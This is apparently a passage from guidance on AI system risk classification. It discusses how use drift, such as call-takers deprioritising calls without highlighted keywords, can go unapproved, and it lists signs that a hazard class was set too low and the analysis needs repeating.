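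This works when an organisation decides to change the use. It is less clear what happens when call-takers gradually start treating calls without highlighted keywords as less urgent. No manager has approved a new purpose, but the software now affects how long callers wait. A deployer can check for this by comparing waiting times for equally serious calls with and without highlighted keywords.

### Signs that a class was set too low

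Any of these is a reason to repeat the hazard analysis:

- Users rely on the output for something that the intended-use statement omits or forbids, and the provider knows it.
- The person who was meant to review each case now spends a few seconds on it, or has moved to other work.
- The incident log is empty after tens of thousands of passes, which suggests that nobody is looking for misses.
- Someone discovers a serious miss by accident, for example because a patient happened to return to the same hospital.
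- The provider has changed the model, its threshold or its built-in instructions since the assessor set the class.
- The system now handles more true cases, or more severe ones, than its tests included.
- The share of cases that the system passes has risen, and nobody can explain why.
- After complaints, the provider rewrites the disclaimer but leaves the product as it was.
- Nobody can produce a list of the cases that the system passed last month, which makes both audits and outcome checks impossible.
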